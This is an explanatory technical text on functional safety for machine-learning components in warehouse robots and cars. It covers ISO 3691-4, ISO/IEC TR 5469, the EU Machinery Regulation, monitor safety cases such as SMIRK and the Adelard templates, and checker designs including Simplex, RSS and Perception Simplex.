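ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. For example, a trained network might plan the path of a robot that drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, while a certified laser scanner sweeps a horizontal plane near the floor. If anything enters a protective field in front of the robot, the scanner triggers the brakes regardless of the planner's output.

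The standard calls for PL d for detecting people and specifies test objects. One is an upright cylinder 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall, roughly the size of a lower leg. Another is a cylinder 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long that lies on the floor. A manufacturer can place these in the robot's path and check that it stops in time. No comparable object exists for testing whether a network recognises people in general.

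The protective field must cover the distance the robot needs to stop. Suppose the loaded robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, the scanner and controller together react in 0.15 seconds, and braking slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The robot then travels 0.23 metres before braking and 1.13 metres while braking, so a field of 1.5 metres is enough, with a small margin. But if the planner commanded 2 metres per second, the robot would need 2.3 metres and could hit a person whom the scanner had detected correctly. The maker therefore adds another safety function, which measures wheel speed and cuts the drive above 1.5 metres per second. The scanner should be credited only together with this speed limit and with brakes that achieve the assumed deceleration under full load.

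Suppose the planner would hit somebody once every ten hours if nothing intervened. The scanner, safety controller and brakes together have two dangerous failures per 10 million hours, which is within PL d. The per-hour measure in effect treats every dangerous failure as if a person were in the way at that moment, so the calculated result is one accident per 5 million hours. The planner receives no credit, so this result stays the same if the planner becomes ten times better or ten times worse.

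The calculation leaves out people whom a working scanner cannot protect, such as a worker who leans out from a packing table above the scanning plane or steps from behind a rack when the robot is half a metre away. If one in 1,000 of the planner's dangerous approaches is like this, the robot has an accident every 10,000 hours, 500 times as often as hardware failures alone would cause one. Meeting PL d does not reduce this risk, so the site has to reduce it with clear space beside the route, barriers or lower speeds at blind corners. The planner's skill also matters, although no standard gives the maker a number for it.

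The scanner can stop the robot for any object because stopping for something harmless, such as a loose piece of plastic wrap, causes only a short delay, and at this speed a sudden stop rarely endangers anyone behind. The scanner provides the same kind of safety envelope as the lidar path in the driverless car, but under much easier conditions.

### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. Its full text is public in the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies uses of AI by how well engineers can assure the technology and by how it affects safety.

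Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. One product may contain several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

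| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible use in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make automatic decisions | A camera network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that reports a dirty scanner window |
| B1, B2 | Only a tool during development, for functions with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A network that helps engineers choose test scenes |
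| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A planner that changes how often the scanner must act |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of segregation and control of behaviour | A planner that cannot defeat the scanner |

Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level, and for all three classes at level D. Class II at levels A to C needs a tailored set of extra requirements. According to the document, no adequate methods were known for Class III at those levels when it was published. It also restricts levels A to C to models that finish learning before operation.

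Whether the warehouse planner belongs in level C or D therefore matters. The document's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the planner does. To argue for level D, the maker has to show that no speed or path the planner might choose can defeat the protection. The speed limit supports this argument, as does the per-hour calculation, which ignores the demand rate. The case of the worker leaning out from the packing table weakens it, because the planner's behaviour still affects the risk there. A maker that claims level D should explain how the site deals with such cases.

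### Switching, limits and voting

The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition also describes three architectures for controlling a learned component's errors. In the first (clause 10.2.2), a monitor detects a possible failure and switches to a non-AI backup, which may be a simpler controller or just a power cut. The monitor can examine the network's inputs, its outputs or internal signals such as the activity of its neurons. Failure detectors for learned robot policies would fit this architecture.

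The document describes the limits of these methods. Simple bounds on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data of a complex system, and classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The alarm must also come early enough for the system, given its momentum, to reach a safe state. The monitor may itself be a learned component, but developers must then justify the approach by considering how independent the monitor is of the network it checks. They should also consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults become visible during operation, how different monitors perform on benchmarks, and what intervention follows. Like the software part of ISO 26262, the document gives no figures for any of this.

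Supervision with constraints (10.2.3) confines the learned component to a safe envelope, which engineers also call a safety cage. The warehouse robot's speed limit is a simple case. If the limits are too tight, the learned controller behaves like the limiter and the benefit of using a network disappears. Limiting only the commands is usually not enough for a moving machine, because it takes time to respond, so the envelope also has to account for its current speed and position. As with the lidar path in the car, the credit does not depend on knowing how the network fails.

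The remaining option (10.2.4) is redundancy, for example several networks that vote on whether a person is present. A maker can use different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to make the networks less likely to fail together. But the document does not establish how much networks trained under the same conditions differ, and it has no single measure of diversity. It suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation covers only the scenes engineers thought to include, so it gives weak support for multiplying the networks' individual error rates.

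### When the safety function itself uses learned vision

A camera with a trained network may be able to distinguish a person from a pallet, which a floor-level scanner cannot do, and it can also see a worker leaning out from a packing table. What the maker must prove about such a camera depends on the functions the maker assigns to it.

If all the camera does is slow the robot when it sees a person five metres away, the scanner's safety function is unchanged. The safety case then doesn't rely on the camera detecting people, so the camera fits level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. The maker should make sure that the camera can never speed the robot up.

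Suppose the maker instead lets the camera suppress the scanner's stop when it classifies the obstacle as a pallet, so that the robot can pass close to stacked goods. The camera's output now determines whether the robot brakes for a person. This is level A1, and the network is now part of a function that needs PL d. The scanner's certificate no longer covers the combination, even though the scanner still works.

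If the maker counted missed people as dangerous failures, PL d would allow fewer than one per million hours. A robot that meets a person in its path ten times an hour could then miss at most one in 10 million. By the zero-event formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 million hours without a miss. A fleet of 500 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would need one year, which is demanding but possible. The scanner could protect people during that year while engineers check whether the camera would have caught each person. A claim of the smallest SIL 1 factor, 10, needs only about 30 consecutive encounters without a miss.

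These totals apply only if the test encounters resemble those in later operation, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition calls a key assumption of statistical evaluation. It recommends including more rare, high-impact events in the tests, in proportion to their risk. This helps engineers find weaknesses, but they must correct for the changed mix before quoting a failure rate.

The older standards offer little help. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO's 2021 report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, does not cover safety systems with AI, such as safety-related sensors, according to the AI Standards Hub abstract (2021).

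*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) is a message to a mailing list for safety engineers from the head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker. Kindermann expects that after an accident today "people would ask why I took that risk and used AI", but adds that people may one day ask why a maker did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Some engineers want only light regulation for risk reduction below SIL 1, where a modest learned safeguard would most easily fit. Kindermann would still ask developers at that level for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works.

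### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The successor to TR 5469 will turn its guidance into requirements, but it was still a draft in October 2026, when the consultancy Reynolds & Moore scheduled a course on it. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), a May presentation by the committee's secretary, lists three parts in progress, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. The third edition of IEC 61508 was also in progress. Comments on the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

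According to the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. Part 1 is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so a maker would still need IEC 61508 or ISO 13849 for the scanner and brakes. The course outline keeps the classification of AI technology and adds AI-specific failure modes, risk reduction methods, and requirements for verification and validation. Reynolds & Moore also list machine learning for safety monitoring among the intended uses. That would give makers of learned monitors a procedure to follow, but the public descriptions give no figure for the credit such a monitor can receive.

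### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will require outside assessment of some learned safety functions, possibly before the technical specification is ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023). The regulation makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories of product. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, describes one category as safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A related category covers such systems when a maker builds them into its own machine and does not sell them separately.

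The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The warehouse robot's learned planner has no such purpose, so it does not fall into these categories, whereas a camera network that decides when to brake does have that purpose. The law gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep learned components out of the safety function, much as IEC 61508 does.

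The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. The European Union's definitions do not include the term, which leaves room to dispute whether it covers a network that the maker trains once and then freezes. A maker that reads the term narrowly could avoid compulsory outside assessment for a frozen person detector that has the same unknown weaknesses as one that keeps learning.

The regulation also requires makers to enable such systems to record data on their safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for a year to demonstrate conformity to national authorities. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. No record allows the driver or a safety representative to find out why. The rule would help an authority investigating the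 accident, but it does not by itself give the driver access to the data.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into machinery law, including those on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Manufacturers should in principle need only one conformity assessment, according to EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

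The Commission has until August 2028 to make the transfer. Ståhl and Romani point out that makers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. From January 2027, outside assessors may therefore have to judge a learned person detector before these requirements apply and without an agreed limit on how many people it is allowed to miss.

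## How is a monitor written into a safety argument?

To get credit for a monitor, a maker has to make claims about its performance that evidence can support or refute. For the driverless city car, the main claim might be that, in daylight and at up to 50 km/h, the monitor and emergency brake prevent at least 90% of the collisions that would otherwise follow when the camera network misses a pedestrian ahead. The table breaks this claim down for a monitor that compares lidar measurements with the world model. The detection, timing and braking figures come from the earlier calculation.

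### The claims and their evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor responds to any solid object in the lane that is absent from the world model | The monitor's specification and an analysis of how the network's errors endanger pedestrians | The network detects the pedestrian but predicts that she will stay on the pavement |
| It detects 95% of the pedestrians the network misses | A set of real misses, replayed through the monitor | The set leaves out the hardest cases |
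| 98% of these detections leave enough time to brake | Delays measured on the car's own computer, and the distances at which pedestrians appear | Pedestrians in the tests appeared too far ahead |
| Braking then prevents the collision in 97% of cases | Brake tests with different loads, tyres and road surfaces | The road is wetter than in the tests |
| The network and monitor have no shared weakness beyond what the 95% reflects | An analysis of shared parts, and joint tests in glare, rain and low light | Dark, wet clothing defeats both sensors |
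| False alarms cause no more accidents than the safety target allows | Long drives that record every alarm, and data on rear-end collisions after hard braking | Traffic follows more closely than in the tests |

The detection rate is the hardest figure to support, because engineers first need a set of pedestrians whom the network missed. They could search recordings for people whom the lidar detected and the network did not, but this set would exclude anyone whom both missed. A lidar-based monitor tested on it would therefore seem to catch nearly all the network's misses. The maker needs another source, such as hand-labelled recordings or staged encounters on a test track.

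If engineers measure the 95% figure on a sound set of misses, it already reflects any weakness the two sensors share under the tested conditions. The separate claim about independence matters for conditions the tests did not cover.

The maker can count false alarms by driving the car with the monitor connected but unable to brake. The recordings show how often the monitor would have braked needlessly, but not how the drivers behind would have reacted.

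The maker also has to justify combining the figures. If the network mostly misses people in the rain, brake tests on dry asphalt do not support the main claim, even if every measurement is correct.

### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) organise this kind of argument around three claims, in templates that the British consultancy Adelard produced for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The claims are that the learned sensor has certain stated properties, that "guards" detect when the system is leaving the region in which it is safe, and that recovery functions bring it back. A side claim justifies concluding from these three that the whole system is safe. Most of the reasoning belongs in that side claim, including why the learned sensor and the guards will not fail from a common cause.

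The templates distinguish guards by what they check. An environment guard detects conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as poor light. A health guard detects signs of trouble inside the network, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits. Each type needs its own evidence. Engineers can test a light sensor on a bench, but a guard against subtle changes in the scene needs trials and simulation, probably with more varied data than they used to validate the network.

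Like any safety envelope, this approach works only if engineers can define a safe region that still leaves the system useful. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even then, a tiny change in the input can sharply change a network's output while keeping it inside the region. In the city car, the network might place a pedestrian on the road in one image and on the pavement in the next, nearly identical image. Both positions are plausible, so a guard that checks only for impossible positions would raise no alarm.

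The templates also include defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a test in which the monitor caught only 80 of 100 misses. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it to be false, such as the fact that all the recordings come from summer. The maker has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the design or make a narrower claim.

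Workshops with outside experts produced a list of defeaters for monitors. For example, a monitor may take too long, be so sensitive that it makes the wider system unsafe, or perform poorly in the same situations as the sensor. Suggested remedies for the last problem include using a different type of input data or a separate computer. The maker can also accept some dependence between the two and allow for it when stating its confidence.

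Even a small dependence between sensor failures can greatly increase the share of objects that a vote among the sensors misses. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote among five independent sensors, each of which detects 90% of objects, detects 99.1%. If some condition blinds all five in 2% of encounters, the vote misses at least 2% of objects, more than twice the 0.9% it would miss if the sensors failed independently.

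The templates' example uses no machine learning in the guards because they need stronger assurance than the sensor. It also assumes conventional recovery software, which engineers can assure by established methods, so the templates do not develop the recovery claim further. A car maker would have to add a good deal to that claim, because a stopped car can be a hazard.

### SMIRK's monitor and its requirements

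Borg and colleagues published the full safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. Unlike the monitor in the Adelard example, SMIRK's monitor is itself a neural network. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

In SMIRK, the radar first detects an object the car would hit in less than four seconds. A trained detector then classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. If it does, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an out-of-distribution input, and SMIRK then does not brake.

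The monitor can therefore only prevent braking, so it cannot help a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. It is meant to stop "ghost braking" for objects that are not people. The team considered ghost braking very hard to control because the driver cannot counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses. The fallback is the human driver, so the argument would not apply to a driverless car.

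The team set limits for the detector and then tested it with and without the monitor. Engineers who had not developed the detector ran the final tests, using human figures and objects that were not in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
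| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first three rows give shares of all images in the stated range, including some without a pedestrian. Other requirements limited position error to 50 cm and set a minimum rate of ten images per second. The largest error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process.

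The monitor can be credited with meeting the limit on false detections, because the detector alone exceeds it. For the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the monitor it meets only the 3% limit.

### What the monitor cost

Within 80 metres, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, adding nine misses for every false detection it removed. It rejected every geometric shape that the detector had mistaken for a person. The 23 remaining false detections were real pedestrians whom the detector had outlined poorly, so braking for them would have been right.

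In earlier tests during development, the monitor added only 20 misses, compared with 2,762 in the final tests. Most of the added misses in the final tests (2,546) involved the only adult man in that test set, a construction worker. The detector alone had missed him in just 54 images. The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected him because his work clothes were unfamiliar.

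The averages understate how badly this affects him. All the added misses were within 50 metres. Every figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so he should appear in roughly 30,000 of the images in that range, which puts his miss rate there at about 8.5%, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and children met them.

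Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in every later image, so wrongly rejecting a person once can disable braking for that person throughout the encounter. SMIRK does not use the monitor within 10 metres, because the monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that distance.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and prevented all but two collisions, both with pedestrians who started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. In 13 scenarios with geometric shapes instead of pedestrians, SMIRK never braked. It also passed repeats with slightly varied conditions. But only four of the 25 pedestrian encounters involved the construction worker, too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects one encounter in ten.

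The written argument includes three claims about the component: it rejects input that does not resemble the training data, to avoid ghost braking; its monitoring is sufficient; and the response is acceptable. AMLAS, the York method, calls for the last two. All three rest on the design that contains the monitor, but a design description is weak evidence of how often a monitor works. The test results are stronger evidence, but they come from a simulated world where the only objects other than people are a few geometric shapes. The claim that the response is acceptable also needs an answer to an obvious defeater, that the rejected object may be a person.

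### Monitoring the assumptions of the argument

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, bases monitoring on a log of deployment assumptions about the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the network is likely to encounter. The maker then claims that it will manage any violation of these assumptions acceptably throughout the system's life. For SMIRK, the log could include the assumption that people on the road dress like the figures in the training data.

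Paterson and colleagues distinguish online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the network against its safety requirements during operation, and the system switches to another component or mode if the network does not meet them. This is difficult because the correct answer is not available during operation, as Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024).

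Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. For example, clinical use of a prostate cancer tool revealed that it could recognise cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard its designers had not identified. Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to build monitors that keep the requirements and evidence valid. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so they recommend combining it with guidance for the whole system, such as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

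A more detailed procedure comes from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. Engineers go through the safety case before release and ask of each claim, assumption and piece of evidence what could happen in operation to defeat it. They then decide what to monitor, how to judge the data and what value should trigger a review. The method uses defeaters much as the Adelard templates do, but extends them to events that have not happened yet. These are some of the examples for an object detector in a car:

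| Part of the argument | What would defeat it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road than in tests | The fleet's missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases represent real operation | The surroundings differ from those expected | Camera images fall outside the range of the test data |
| The test platform represents the car | Someone changes a sensor or processor | A notice of the change |
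| Sound development produced the detector | The software has changed since release | The car runs an unapproved version |

When a trigger occurs, engineers work out which parts of the safety case it affects. They may find that other sensors compensate for the problem and record that as a rebuttal. If they cannot rebut the new evidence, the operator has to act, for example by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain places or grounding the fleet.

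Like the safety performance indicators in UL 4600, most of these monitors check whether the safety case still holds rather than prevent a particular accident. The 10% margin in the example is cautious because the detector did much better in tests than required, so a breach still leaves time to investigate.

The maker also has to choose a distance long enough for the comparison to be meaningful. At the earlier rate of one miss per 10,000 km, a car would miss an average of 0.16 pedestrians in 1,000 miles, so a single miss would exceed the trigger. A 10% increase would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only after the fleet had driven about 2.7 million km, over which about 270 misses would be expected. A large fleet can cover that distance, but the trigger would be of little use in a small trial.

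### What companies publish about their monitors

The car itself needs a faster signal. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pedestrian at a crossing. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the network misses the pedestrian, but the car cannot measure this directly. The specialists who build the network may suggest substitutes, such as disagreement among several networks, or the weather, time of day and speed. A manufacturer that relies on a substitute must also claim in its safety argument that the substitute gives warning when misses become more likely, and support that claim with recorded misses.

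Schubert and colleagues report that the robotaxi company Zoox has a "robot monitor" intended to assess the vehicle's health across hardware and software, and that Waymo applies comparable principles. They assume that such companies follow defined processes when choosing what to monitor, but know of none that is public. A published description shows that a company has a monitor, but to judge the credit a safety argument gives it, an outside reader would also need the claimed detection rate, the conditions in which the company measured it and the number of false alarms.

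## Can a conventional checker keep a learned controller safe?

A conventional checker can keep a learned controller within limits that engineers have written down, provided the checker has accurate data on where everything around the car is. It takes the action the controller proposes, such as holding 50 km/h, and calculates whether the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, without examining the network. The calculation uses only basic mechanics, so engineers can verify the software by established methods. But it depends on the positions and speeds of other road users, which in most cars come from the learned perception that the maker hoped to rely on less.

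### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is Simplex, from the 1990s, which runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but is too complex to verify, and may contain a neural network. The other is simple, conservative and thoroughly verified. The complex controller drives until the car is about to enter a state where the simple one could no longer prevent an accident, at which point the simple one takes over.

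To find that point, the designer defines two sets of states, as Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control*. The safe region contains the states within the system's operating limits that involve no accident. The recovery region is a smaller set inside it, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The boundary of the recovery region is the switching condition.

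Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 50 km/h towards a barrier, and the simple controller can only brake, at 8 m/s². The car needs 12 metres to stop, so the recovery region ends 12 metres from the barrier. The switch has to act earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² in between, the car could travel 1.4 metres and then need 12.4 metres to stop. The switch must therefore hand control to the simple controller if it finds the car within 13.8 metres of the barrier. Engineers have to verify the brakes, the simple controller, the switch and this calculation, but not the network.

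The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to Chow and colleagues. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

Roads are less orderly, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can put the car outside the recovery region before any switch could have acted. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note that Simplex assumes engineers can determine the envelope at design time, and they relax this "closed world assumption" in their design.

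### Doer and checker

In the doer/checker pattern, the doer proposes an action and the checker approves or vetoes it. The checker does not need to be able to drive, which keeps it small. But a veto leaves the car without a command, so another part must stop the car. Under ISO 26262, the checker and the stopping function must meet the strict safety requirement, and the doer can have a lower ASIL.

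Törngren and colleagues combine this idea with Simplex. Their safety supervisor has its own simpler sensing and planning, and it can stop the car or steer it to the side of the road. An emergency stop alone is not enough, because a car stopped in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway is in danger. If the supervisor fails, the car must also go to a minimal risk condition, since it would otherwise continue without protection. The supervisor and the main driving channel should be different enough that one flaw cannot disable both, yet consistent enough that the supervisor takes over only when necessary. These aims conflict, because very different channels will disagree more often.

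A checker also enforces only the limits its designers gave it. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) corrupted a simulated car's high-level commands so that it skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up its travel budget, without necessarily driving dangerously. In 108 runs, a Simplex-style monitor detected none of these faults, which is unsurprising because it had no rule about checkpoints or restricted areas. The car completed its mission about 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked the mission rules raised the completion rate to 73%. A restricted area could be a closed road with people working on it, so a manufacturer that credits a collision checker should not assume that the checker covers such cases.

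### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of limits for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max),

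or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time and must then brake by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max.

Two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), one behind the other. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s², and it then brakes at b_min = 6 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 6.9 metres during the response time, plus 0.3 metres from accelerating, and then needs 18.5 metres to stop. The front car stops within 12.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 6.9 + 0.3 + 18.5 − 12.1 = 13.6 metres.

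If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make a "proper response", the RSS term for keeping within the acceleration limit during the response time and then braking by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not start. The proof is by induction. A collision cannot happen unless the gap first becomes unsafe, and at that moment the formula leaves just enough room for the proper response. The rear car therefore gets through each dangerous episode without a collision and starts the next one from a safe gap. With several cars nearby, the checker calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

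RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that software can check than as a method of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats it as a control envelope: the car may accelerate or brake freely while its distance is safe, but must otherwise make the prescribed response. A learned planner can therefore be the doer, with RSS as the checker.

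### What the proof assumes

The guarantee holds only under certain assumptions:

- **The car ahead brakes no harder than b_max.** If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 16.0 metres, and a car following at 13.6 metres can hit it. If the checker allowed for unlimited braking, it would treat every car ahead as stationary and demand 25.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider such driving too defensive for normal traffic and want regulators to help set the values.
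- **The car itself responds in time and brakes as hard as b_min.** Ice or worn tyres can make this false.
- **Hidden road users behave reasonably.** The car may assume that a pedestrian behind a parked bus will not dart into the road.
- **The world model is correct.** The driving policy starts from what the paper calls a "utopic sensing state", which faithfully represents the surroundings.

The assumption about hidden road users matters for credit because RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes an accident, whereas the accident rate in a safety case normally counts every accident. If someone runs out from behind a bus 10 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h can obey every RSS rule and still hit them. A maker therefore cannot convert compliance with RSS directly into a coverage figure.

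If the world model puts the car ahead at 20 metres when it is at 10, the checker approves a gap that is too short. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, the checker applies no limit for them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this kind of error a safety-critical miss and propose to make it rare by majority vote among separately developed sensing systems. The vote helps only to the extent that those systems fail independently.

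### Assured and unassured guards

Bloomfield and Rushby classify guarded systems by whether the guard itself depends on AI. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard can check and enforce safety without using AI or machine learning for either perception or action. One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is leaving the block, and conventional guidance can turn it back. They also mention that ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses guarding complex functions with conventionally engineered components.

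In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on AI, usually for perception. A driverless car whose RSS checker uses the network's world model is an example, even if engineers have proved the checker's code correct.

Suppose nine out of ten hazardous situations arise because the network has missed something, and one arises because the planner has made a bad decision about objects in the world model. A perfect checker that reads that model can prevent only the situations caused by the planner, so its coverage is at most 0.10 and it can be credited with reducing the accident rate by about a tenth. In the running example, the city car, every hazardous situation starts with a missed pedestrian, so the checker's coverage is zero.

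Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| The guard checks actions against the network's world model | Engineers may verify the guard but cannot assure it |
| The guard has a separate learned perception system | Not assured, since the guard's model may be the wrong one |
| Different learned perception systems build one shared model, which the guard checks | Weakly assured |
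| A conventional backup guard has its own conventional sensing | Assured, if its coverage and interventions can be justified |
| The backup guard is combined with a guard that checks actions | Assured by the backup, with fewer emergency interventions |

The backup guard gives the strongest argument, but its interventions are crude. It may brake hard for an empty cardboard box that the network has recognised as safe to drive over, because the backup detects only an obstruction. It may also fail to cover some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which production emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing about sideways collisions at junctions. They also report the counter-argument that a last-second guard needs no list of causes, because it can only brake or swerve.

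As an improvement, they suggest several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while on a motorway a guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed. The car would then need an assured way to recognise which conditions it is in.

### Perception Simplex

A checker can avoid relying on the faulty world model if it detects obstacles itself. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) places a conventional lidar program beside the neural network and uses it only to find objects the network has missed. Like the lidar path in the ASIL decomposition example, the program does not classify objects. It needs only the distance to each one and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

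The program checks each vertical column of lidar points from the ground up. Successive points on a road lie at a shallow slope, so a change of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. The researchers use this rule and the angles of the laser beams to derive how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. They could not derive such a limit for a neural network.

The decision rule is just as simple. For each obstacle the lidar program finds, the checker looks for a matching object in the network's output. It brakes only if it finds no match and the car could hit the obstacle before stopping.

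The detection limit also gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle:

v = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L,

where a is the car's braking, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulated car, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds. The researchers calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, for an obstacle as high as the back of a saloon car (0.75 metres). This corresponds to a D of about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres, because its beams are too far apart at longer distances to guarantee detection.

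Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar program on recordings of 16 clear-weather drives from Waymo's public data. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other ten to a single vehicle that the program had split in two. The result is encouraging, but the 7,565 obstacles include the same vehicles in successive frames, so they are much weaker evidence than 7,565 separate encounters would be.

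They then ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead and starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. They deleted the vehicle from the network's output in a third of the simulations. Below 17.71 m/s, the checker did as well as a car that braked fully from the start, but above that speed it had more collisions.

The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds is too short. The measured worst cases for the checker's two steps add up to 0.048 seconds, not counting any wait for sensor data. With a delay of 0.048 seconds, the limit falls slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

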